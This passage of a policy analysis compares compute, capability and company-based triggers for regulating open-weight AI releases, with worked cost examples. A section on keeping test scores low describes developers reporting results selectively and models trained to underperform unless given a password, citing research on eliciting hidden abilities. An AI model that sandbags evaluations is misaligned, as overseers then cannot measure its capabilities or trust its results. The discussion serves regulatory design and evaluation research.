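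Under a separate clause in the vetoed SB 1047, a fine-tuned model would have become a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The compute condition was the harder one to meet, because that much compute cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. But the clause applied only if the starting model was already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a model below the main threshold would apparently not have counted, so the model in the example would have been outside the bill.

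The original model, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is already above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Here that limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the second company stays below it.

The EU result changes if the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute. For a systemic-risk model, the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the addition is three times that. A company can therefore have duties just because the original developer kept its compute figure secret. Repeated modification is another weakness if regulators compare each addition with the model immediately before it. Three companies that each add 30% in turn would raise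 the model's total from 4 × 10^25 to 8.8 × 10^25, and none of them would exceed a third.

The abandoned American export control, ECCN 4E091, also counted fine-tuning, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. It exempted a closed model built on a published one if the additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The 5 × 10^25 model would have been below the main threshold anyway. The 1.05 × 10^26 model would have been above it but exempt, because its additional training took only 10^25 operations.

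The table compares both versions of the example. For ECCN 4E091, it assumes that the second company keeps its modified weights private.

| Clause | 4 × 10^25 plus 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 plus 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Addition counts; below the threshold | Addition counts; frontier model |
| California SB 1047 | Addition does not count | Addition does not count |
| EU guidelines | Original has systemic risk; modifier not a provider | Original has systemic risk; modifier not a provider |
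| US ECCN 4E091 | Below the threshold | Above the threshold, but exempt |
| Pistillo and Villalobos' 15% proposal | Addition counts; below the American threshold | Addition does not count |

ECCN 4E091 also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, but it measured strength by training operations, according to Mondaq. If someone had published a mediocre model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, every closed model trained with less would have been exempt, including much more capable ones. Comparing test results would have served the exemption's purpose better.

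None of the five clauses depends on what the additional training taught the model, so 10^25 FLOP spent on translation counts the same as 10^25 FLOP spent on writing exploits. An early draft of SB 1047 came closer to measuring ability, though only general ability. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have reduced the advantage of splitting, merging or enlarging models. But in 2024 nobody knew of a released model trained with that much compute, so developers would have had to guess the benchmark score that applied.

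### Keeping a test score low

A developer can also get below a test-based threshold by testing badly. It can allow too few attempts, leave out useful tools or skip the fine-tuning an attacker would do. Some developers may lack the skill or time to test well. A rule that sets a minimum testing effort, including the tools, number of attempts and amount of fine-tuning, makes a poor test easier to recognise, whatever the reason for it.

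A developer can keep a model's score under a line without changing the model by reporting test results selectively. Suppose a model can solve half of all the tasks in a field, and each test uses 20 tasks drawn at random. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score would report about 37% on average. A regulator can prevent this by having the tester register the plan in advance and submit every result, including those from abandoned runs.

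Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because the test may be sound. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. Testers usually need the weights, not just prompt access, to do this. The method may fail if nobody can supply good examples of the dangerous task.

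It also matters who chooses and pays the testers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. The experiment assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. AI testing is less routine than measuring emissions, but a regulator could copy all three measures.

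Developers can also prepare for a fixed protocol, so part of the test should use hidden tasks, as with general benchmarks. The tester should record a digital fingerprint of the weights so that anyone can check that the developer published the file that was tested. If the developer trains the model further after the test, the fingerprint changes and the tester can repeat the relevant parts of the test.

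Penalties discourage cheating only if they are large enough in relation to the chance of getting caught. A company that expects to gain G from a false result has no financial reason to submit one if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of detection and F is the fine. If the gain is $50 million and the chance is 20%, the fine has to exceed $250 million. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. The EU Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, so a company would need turnover of more than about $8.3 billion to face a fine of $250 million. Publishing the weights does raise the chance of detection, since outsiders can retest the model for years, but by then it is too late to withdraw it.

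### Clustering just below a threshold

Companies in other fields often stop just short of a threshold. In France, many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, and far more firms report having 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

Some of those firms may have under-reported their headcount rather than stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, found a much weaker cluster in payroll records than in the headcounts that firms declared themselves. Developers could likewise under-report training compute if a rule relied on their own figures. Cloud companies' records could provide an independent check, as payroll records did in France.

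Staying just under a compute threshold would make a developer's model only slightly less capable. If the part of a model's loss that compute can reduce scales as C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, cutting a run from 1.02 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP raises that part by about 0.1%. As with benchmark scores, a company is more likely to stay under the threshold deliberately if crossing it would stop the company from publishing the weights.

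Outsiders would struggle to see such a cluster among AI models. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from benchmark scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far more than the margin a developer would need to stay under the threshold. A regulator could look for clustering by requiring developers to declare their training compute once it reaches half the threshold, with no other duties until they cross it. Several declared runs at 95% to 99% of the threshold would be a good reason to audit them.

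### "Any of" and "all of"

Combining triggers affects both how often a rule misclassifies models and how easily developers can game it. Suppose two proxies each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly select 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models selected |
|---|---|---|
| Either proxy alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any of the two | 4% | 19% |
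| All of the two | 36% | 1% |

Real proxies would not work this well together because their errors overlap. For example, a small distilled model can fall below both a compute and a parameter threshold. Still, a rule that covers models crossing any one threshold is harder to evade, since a developer has to stay below all of them. If a rule covers only models that cross every threshold, the developer needs to stay below only the easiest one. SB 1047's joint condition on compute and cost had this weakness.

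It is easy to misread how the conditions in China's draft combine. The Straits Times describes the draft as restricting models trained on "important data" that also have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the global top ten. JT&N reads the data condition as a separate ground for restriction, and treats compute, size and capability as alternatives. If the newspaper's version were correct, a developer could avoid the restriction by leaving out the important data, however large or capable the model was.

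For exemptions, by contrast, "all of" is the stricter form. China's draft has an exemption for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1% important data. JT&N explains that the important data must also not substantially improve research ability in core technologies, and that the developer must take security measures. If the percentage were the only condition, a developer that had used 30 billion tokens of important data in a total of 20 trillion could lower the share from 0.15% to 0.1% by adding 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, assuming officials measure the share in tokens. The other conditions make such dilution much less useful.

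An "any of" rule catches a larger number of harmless models, so developers need a way to challenge the result. Under the EU Act, a provider that claims its model is an exception must support that claim with evidence, which makes sense because the provider has the model and the training records. For an open-weight model, the evidence should include tests of versions fine-tuned as a capable attacker would, and the regulator should decide before the developer publishes the weights.

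The Commission can designate models below the EU threshold, so a developer gains less by stopping just short of it. But designation makes it harder for developers to predict which rules will apply, and the Commission can only designate a model it knows about. Developers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, often before training ends. They don't have to do this for models below it, so the Commission may first learn of one after its weights are public. Requiring developers to declare models at half the threshold would give the Commission some warning about the larger of these models, but not about small ones distilled from a frontier model.

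## Should a proxy decide release, or only decide which models are tested?

Even the main defenders of compute thresholds don't want compute alone to decide whether a developer may publish a model. Heim and Koessler would use it as a first filter. People who agree on that still disagree about which models need testing, which companies should have to test them, and whether a bad result should stop a release.

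### Compute to select, tests to decide

Transformer describes a two-stage system in which every model above a compute threshold goes through dangerous-capability tests, and the government restricts only the models with bad results. The argument for the threshold is mostly about cost. Without it, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that nobody expects to be dangerous, which Transformer thinks would put many start-ups out of business while the largest companies could easily pay. It also rejects filters such as the number of users, because many of them can't be measured until after release, which is too late for open weights.

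Koessler and colleagues add a way to set the threshold for the tests. A regulator decides how much added risk is acceptable, works out which ability would push the risk past that level, and uses that ability as the threshold. Suppose it accepts one extra successful attack every ten years and expects 50 groups a year to try. A model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points, since 50 × 0.002 is 0.1 attacks a year. Koessler and colleagues would let such risk estimates inform the threshold but not determine it, because the estimates are unreliable and companies would have a reason to understate the risk.

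Under this system, nobody has to test a model the filter misses, and its developer cannot recall it once the weights are public.

Transformer's argument is also about when a danger first appears, which it expects to happen in the largest models. It doesn't address whether the threshold should fall later, as smaller models gain the same ability, though that is when most open-weight models arrive. The essay suggests a partial remedy, which it calls "a bit of a fudge", of testing any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. A developer would need some measure of its model's ability to know whether this clause applied, though a cheap general benchmark could provide one.

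### Testing open and closed models alike

In a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He opposes a ban on open weights. He thinks the tests should determine whether an open model poses more risk than a closed one and whether its developer can reduce that risk, and that lawmakers should not assume the answers. He also thinks a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

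A rule like this would apply to a model based on its capabilities, so a developer couldn't avoid it by distilling a stronger model or using little compute. But Amodei's post gives no number for "sufficiently capable". The rule would exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from start-ups and universities, so a regulator would need some proxy to identify them before the full tests.

Critics also doubt the motives behind such proposals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that some, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Amodei replied in August that rules can burden the most advanced companies more than their challengers. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*,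 he supports testing open-weight models "as they approach the frontier". That would spare many small developers from testing, but once the frontier is advanced enough, even a model well behind it can be dangerous.

### The triggers in Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's legislative proposals have changed several times in six months. Its June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute criterion with one based on capability. Until then, a company with $300 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending could publish a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without any mandatory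 test, which is hard to reconcile with testing all sufficiently capable models.

Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and serious enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay the outside evaluators who look for such risks, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

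Requiring a near-term risk makes some sense for a closed model, because a judge can suspend the model once the danger becomes clear. The requirement suits open weights badly, because a judge cannot suspend a model after its weights are published, and an attack might come two years later with the help of software that did not exist when the judge considered the case.

After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described a broader aim, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wanted the department to be able to seek a block, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, on any model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards.

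Amodei's principles of 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), move further in that direction. According to the Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026), the government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, describes the same power and adds that a government agency would set the limits, that the risk would not have to be imminent, and that Amodei prefers this to caps on compute. Capability would therefore trigger a block under the November principles, but neither account gives a figure for the limits.

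For an open release, the matching safeguards would have to keep working after publication, and few do, so a capability limit of this kind would come close to banning the publication of any model above it, much like the High level in OpenAI's framework.

Hot Air also objects that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the paper says is about a hundredth of what today's frontier models take. The objection is fair if the threshold brings heavy duties. But 10^25 is arguably too high as a filter for deciding which open-weight models to test, since DeepSeek-V3 took only about a third of that.

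Mandatory tests might change little if nobody decides in advance what counts as failing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports requiring tests but points out that the major companies already test their models before release. He worries that companies could write one document to satisfy the law and use another to make their real decisions.

The US Constitution may also limit any power to block publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Under the court order process in Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would at least review each block.

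### Waiting for evidence of marginal risk

In 2024, NTIA advised against restricting open weights. It said there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, and too little to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It worried that a ban would make it harder to collect better evidence, because researchers and regulators learn about the risks and benefits of open models partly by studying the ones developers publish.

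NTIA wanted officials to list specific risks and give each one early indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. The responses ranged from measures outside the model, such as controls on physical materials, to a complete ban on distributing it. Compute could help select models for a closer look, but restricting a model would require evidence that the marginal risk substantially outweighed the marginal benefit.

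NTIA used the abilities of closed models as one early indicator, since open-weight models usually gain the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". For cyber tasks, the delay is now four to seven months, according to AISI figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. By comparison, New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. A legislature that began writing a rule when a closed model proved dangerous would probably finish after an open-weight model had caught up. Monitoring can therefore prevent a dangerous release only if thresholds and responses are ready beforehand and officials have the legal power to use them.

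More than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the industry letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They concede that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They warn against "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

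Hugging Face's experience supports part of this. After the July attack, it turned to the open model GLM-5.2, which it could not have used for defense if a rule had kept the model from being published.

But demonstrated harm is a poor trigger for a rule about release. No rule can now withdraw the DeepSeek model that CrowdStrike, one of the signatories, linked to attacks. Such evidence can justify restricting a later model, but only if that model would add to what hackers can already do. NTIA's approach works better here because it lets officials act on predicted abilities. NTIA notes that restrictions may work best before any open-weight model has an ability, since removing it afterwards may be impossible.

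Amodei's objection to the letter is that broad access may help attackers more than defenders, particularly in biology. If he is right about biology but the signatories are right about software, the same release could do net good in software and net harm in biology. A regulator would then need a different standard of evidence for each field.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers rather than individual models. Their rule would apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products also change quickly and can be risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a rule based on a model's properties to go out of date, partly because a powerful system may combine several models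 with other software and use a lot of compute when it runs.

A company-based rule can also cover dangers that no test of a finished model would find, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or someone stealing an unpublished training method. It would apply to few companies, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms developing frontier systems. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball's later proposal for a federal law, would require developers whose yearly research spending passes a threshold to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks.

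With open weights, a small company can publish a dangerous model as widely as a large one can. By Epoch AI's figures, a threshold at a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending for one year would have missed both MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). Z.ai later published GLM-5.3, which produced the Firefox exploits.

A defender of this approach could reply that large companies usually develop new abilities first, so regulating them gives the government early warning. Stricter security also makes their models harder to steal or distil. This would slow the spread of some abilities but would not stop a small developer from publishing a model that already had them.

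Ball and Ramakrishnan allow rules about particular models alongside rules for companies, so a government could add a testing duty for anyone who plans to publish the weights of a sufficiently capable model. That would close the gap for small developers, but officials would again need a measurable property of the model to decide who has to test.

### Publishing in exchange for legal protection

The Manhattan Institute wants independent evaluations to lead to more open releases. Leading American developers have asked Congress for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute would have Congress grant it on the condition that any company using the exemption commits to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each only after it passes an independent risk evaluation.

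The exemption would not stop a company from being sued over harm caused by a model it published. Protection from such lawsuits would be a different kind of safe harbour, which Amodei opposes. He argues that complying with AI law should not shield a company from liability.

The trade would give companies an incentive to submit a model for evaluation. It would also give users a tested alternative to Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. But it would do nothing about developers who didn't want the exemption, including Chinese ones. A fixed schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators if a company risked losing its exemption by missing a release date.

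The institute wants the released models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives but still safe to publish. These goals are in tension because a model better than every existing open-weight model gives everyone, including attackers, more capability. It adds little risk only if the improvement is mostly in harmless skills. The institute thinks that some models can meet both requirements, but admits that the range may be narrow.

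### A year of 200 releases

The choice depends partly on how many mistakes each approach would make. In the earlier example, developers want to publish 200 models in a year, four of them dangerous. A compute filter selects 20, including three of the four. Suppose a dangerous-capability test identifies 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Tests | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked |
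|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Block everything the filter selects | 0 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Filter, then test | 20 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Test every model | 200 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 19.6 |

The fractions are averages over many such years. Blocking every model the filter selects stops 20 models a year, three of them dangerous. Testing those 20 and blocking only the ones that fail allows 15.3 more harmless models to be released each year, but also 0.3 more dangerous ones. Testing every model blocks the largest number of dangerous models, but it also blocks more harmless ones than the filter alone.

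That last result arises because 196 of the 200 models are harmless, so even a test that is right nine times out of ten produces many false alarms. Only about 16% of flagged models are dangerous when every model is tested, compared with about 61% when only the selected models are tested. A filter therefore reduces false alarms for harmless models and saves their developers the price of a test.

To compare the rules, one can put a price on each kind of mistake:

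total cost = m × H + w × B + n × T

Here m is the number of dangerous models released, and H is the expected harm from each. The number of harmless models blocked is w, and B is the public's loss from each. The number of tests is n, and T is the price of each. For illustration, let B be $20 million and T be $2 million.

With those prices, having no restriction is cheapest if H is below about $27 million. Filtering and then testing is cheapest if H is between about $27 million and $800 million, and testing every model is cheapest above that. Blocking everything the filter selects is never cheapest in this example, though it could be if tests cost more or made more mistakes.

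The expected harm, H, can vary widely. A 10% chance of a $500 million cyberattack gives an H of $50 million, which favours filtering first. A 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster gives an H of $2 billion, which favours testing every model. Much of the dispute between Amodei and the letter's signatories comes from different beliefs about H and about how much a blocked model would have helped defenders.

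A better filter can matter as much as a better test. Suppose a broader filter selected 60 models, including all four dangerous ones. The test would block 3.6 of the four, the same number as if every model were tested, but it would block only 5.6 harmless models instead of 19.6. Developers would also run 140 fewer tests. Real filters miss some of the same models, so a regulator couldn't count on a broader filter to select all four.

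### When a mistake cannot be undone

Suppose a dangerous model causes an expected $15 million of harm for each month it is available, whether it is closed or has open weights. If it is closed and its developer withdraws it after three months, the total is $45 million, and filtering first is cheapest at the prices above. If it has open weights and remains useful to attackers for five years, the total is $900 million, so testing every model is cheapest.

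But five years may be too long, because other developers might release a similar model. If an equally dangerous open-weight model would appear in four months anyway, blocking this one prevents only $60 million of harm, and filtering first is cheapest again. If an equivalent is already public, the added harm may be close to zero, and leaving the model unrestricted is cheapest. This is the strongest argument for NTIA's focus on marginal risk.

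Testing would prevent much more harm if the rule also applied to the developer of the later model, because it would then delay every equivalent release instead of only the first. Amodei writes that tests would need to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because preventing them is in its interest too. NTIA likewise said that the effect of restricting weights depends significantly on whether other countries agree on what to restrict. A strict national rule can still keep a country's own developers from publishing first, but its benefit shrinks as foreign developers catch up.

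A regulator can usually correct the mistake of blocking a harmless model. The developer can ask for another test and publish later, though the model may have lost much of its value by then. Suppose every model takes the test, those it flags take a second one, and the government blocks only the models that fail both. If the two tests make unrelated errors, the government would stop 3.2 of the four dangerous models and block two harmless ones. This takes about 223 tests, compared with 20 for filtering first, but it stops more dangerous models and blocks only slightly more harmless ones.

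The second test would have to use different tasks and preferably different testers, because rerunning the first test would probably repeat many of its errors. It would also have to take place before the weights were published, because the developer could not act on a failed result afterwards.
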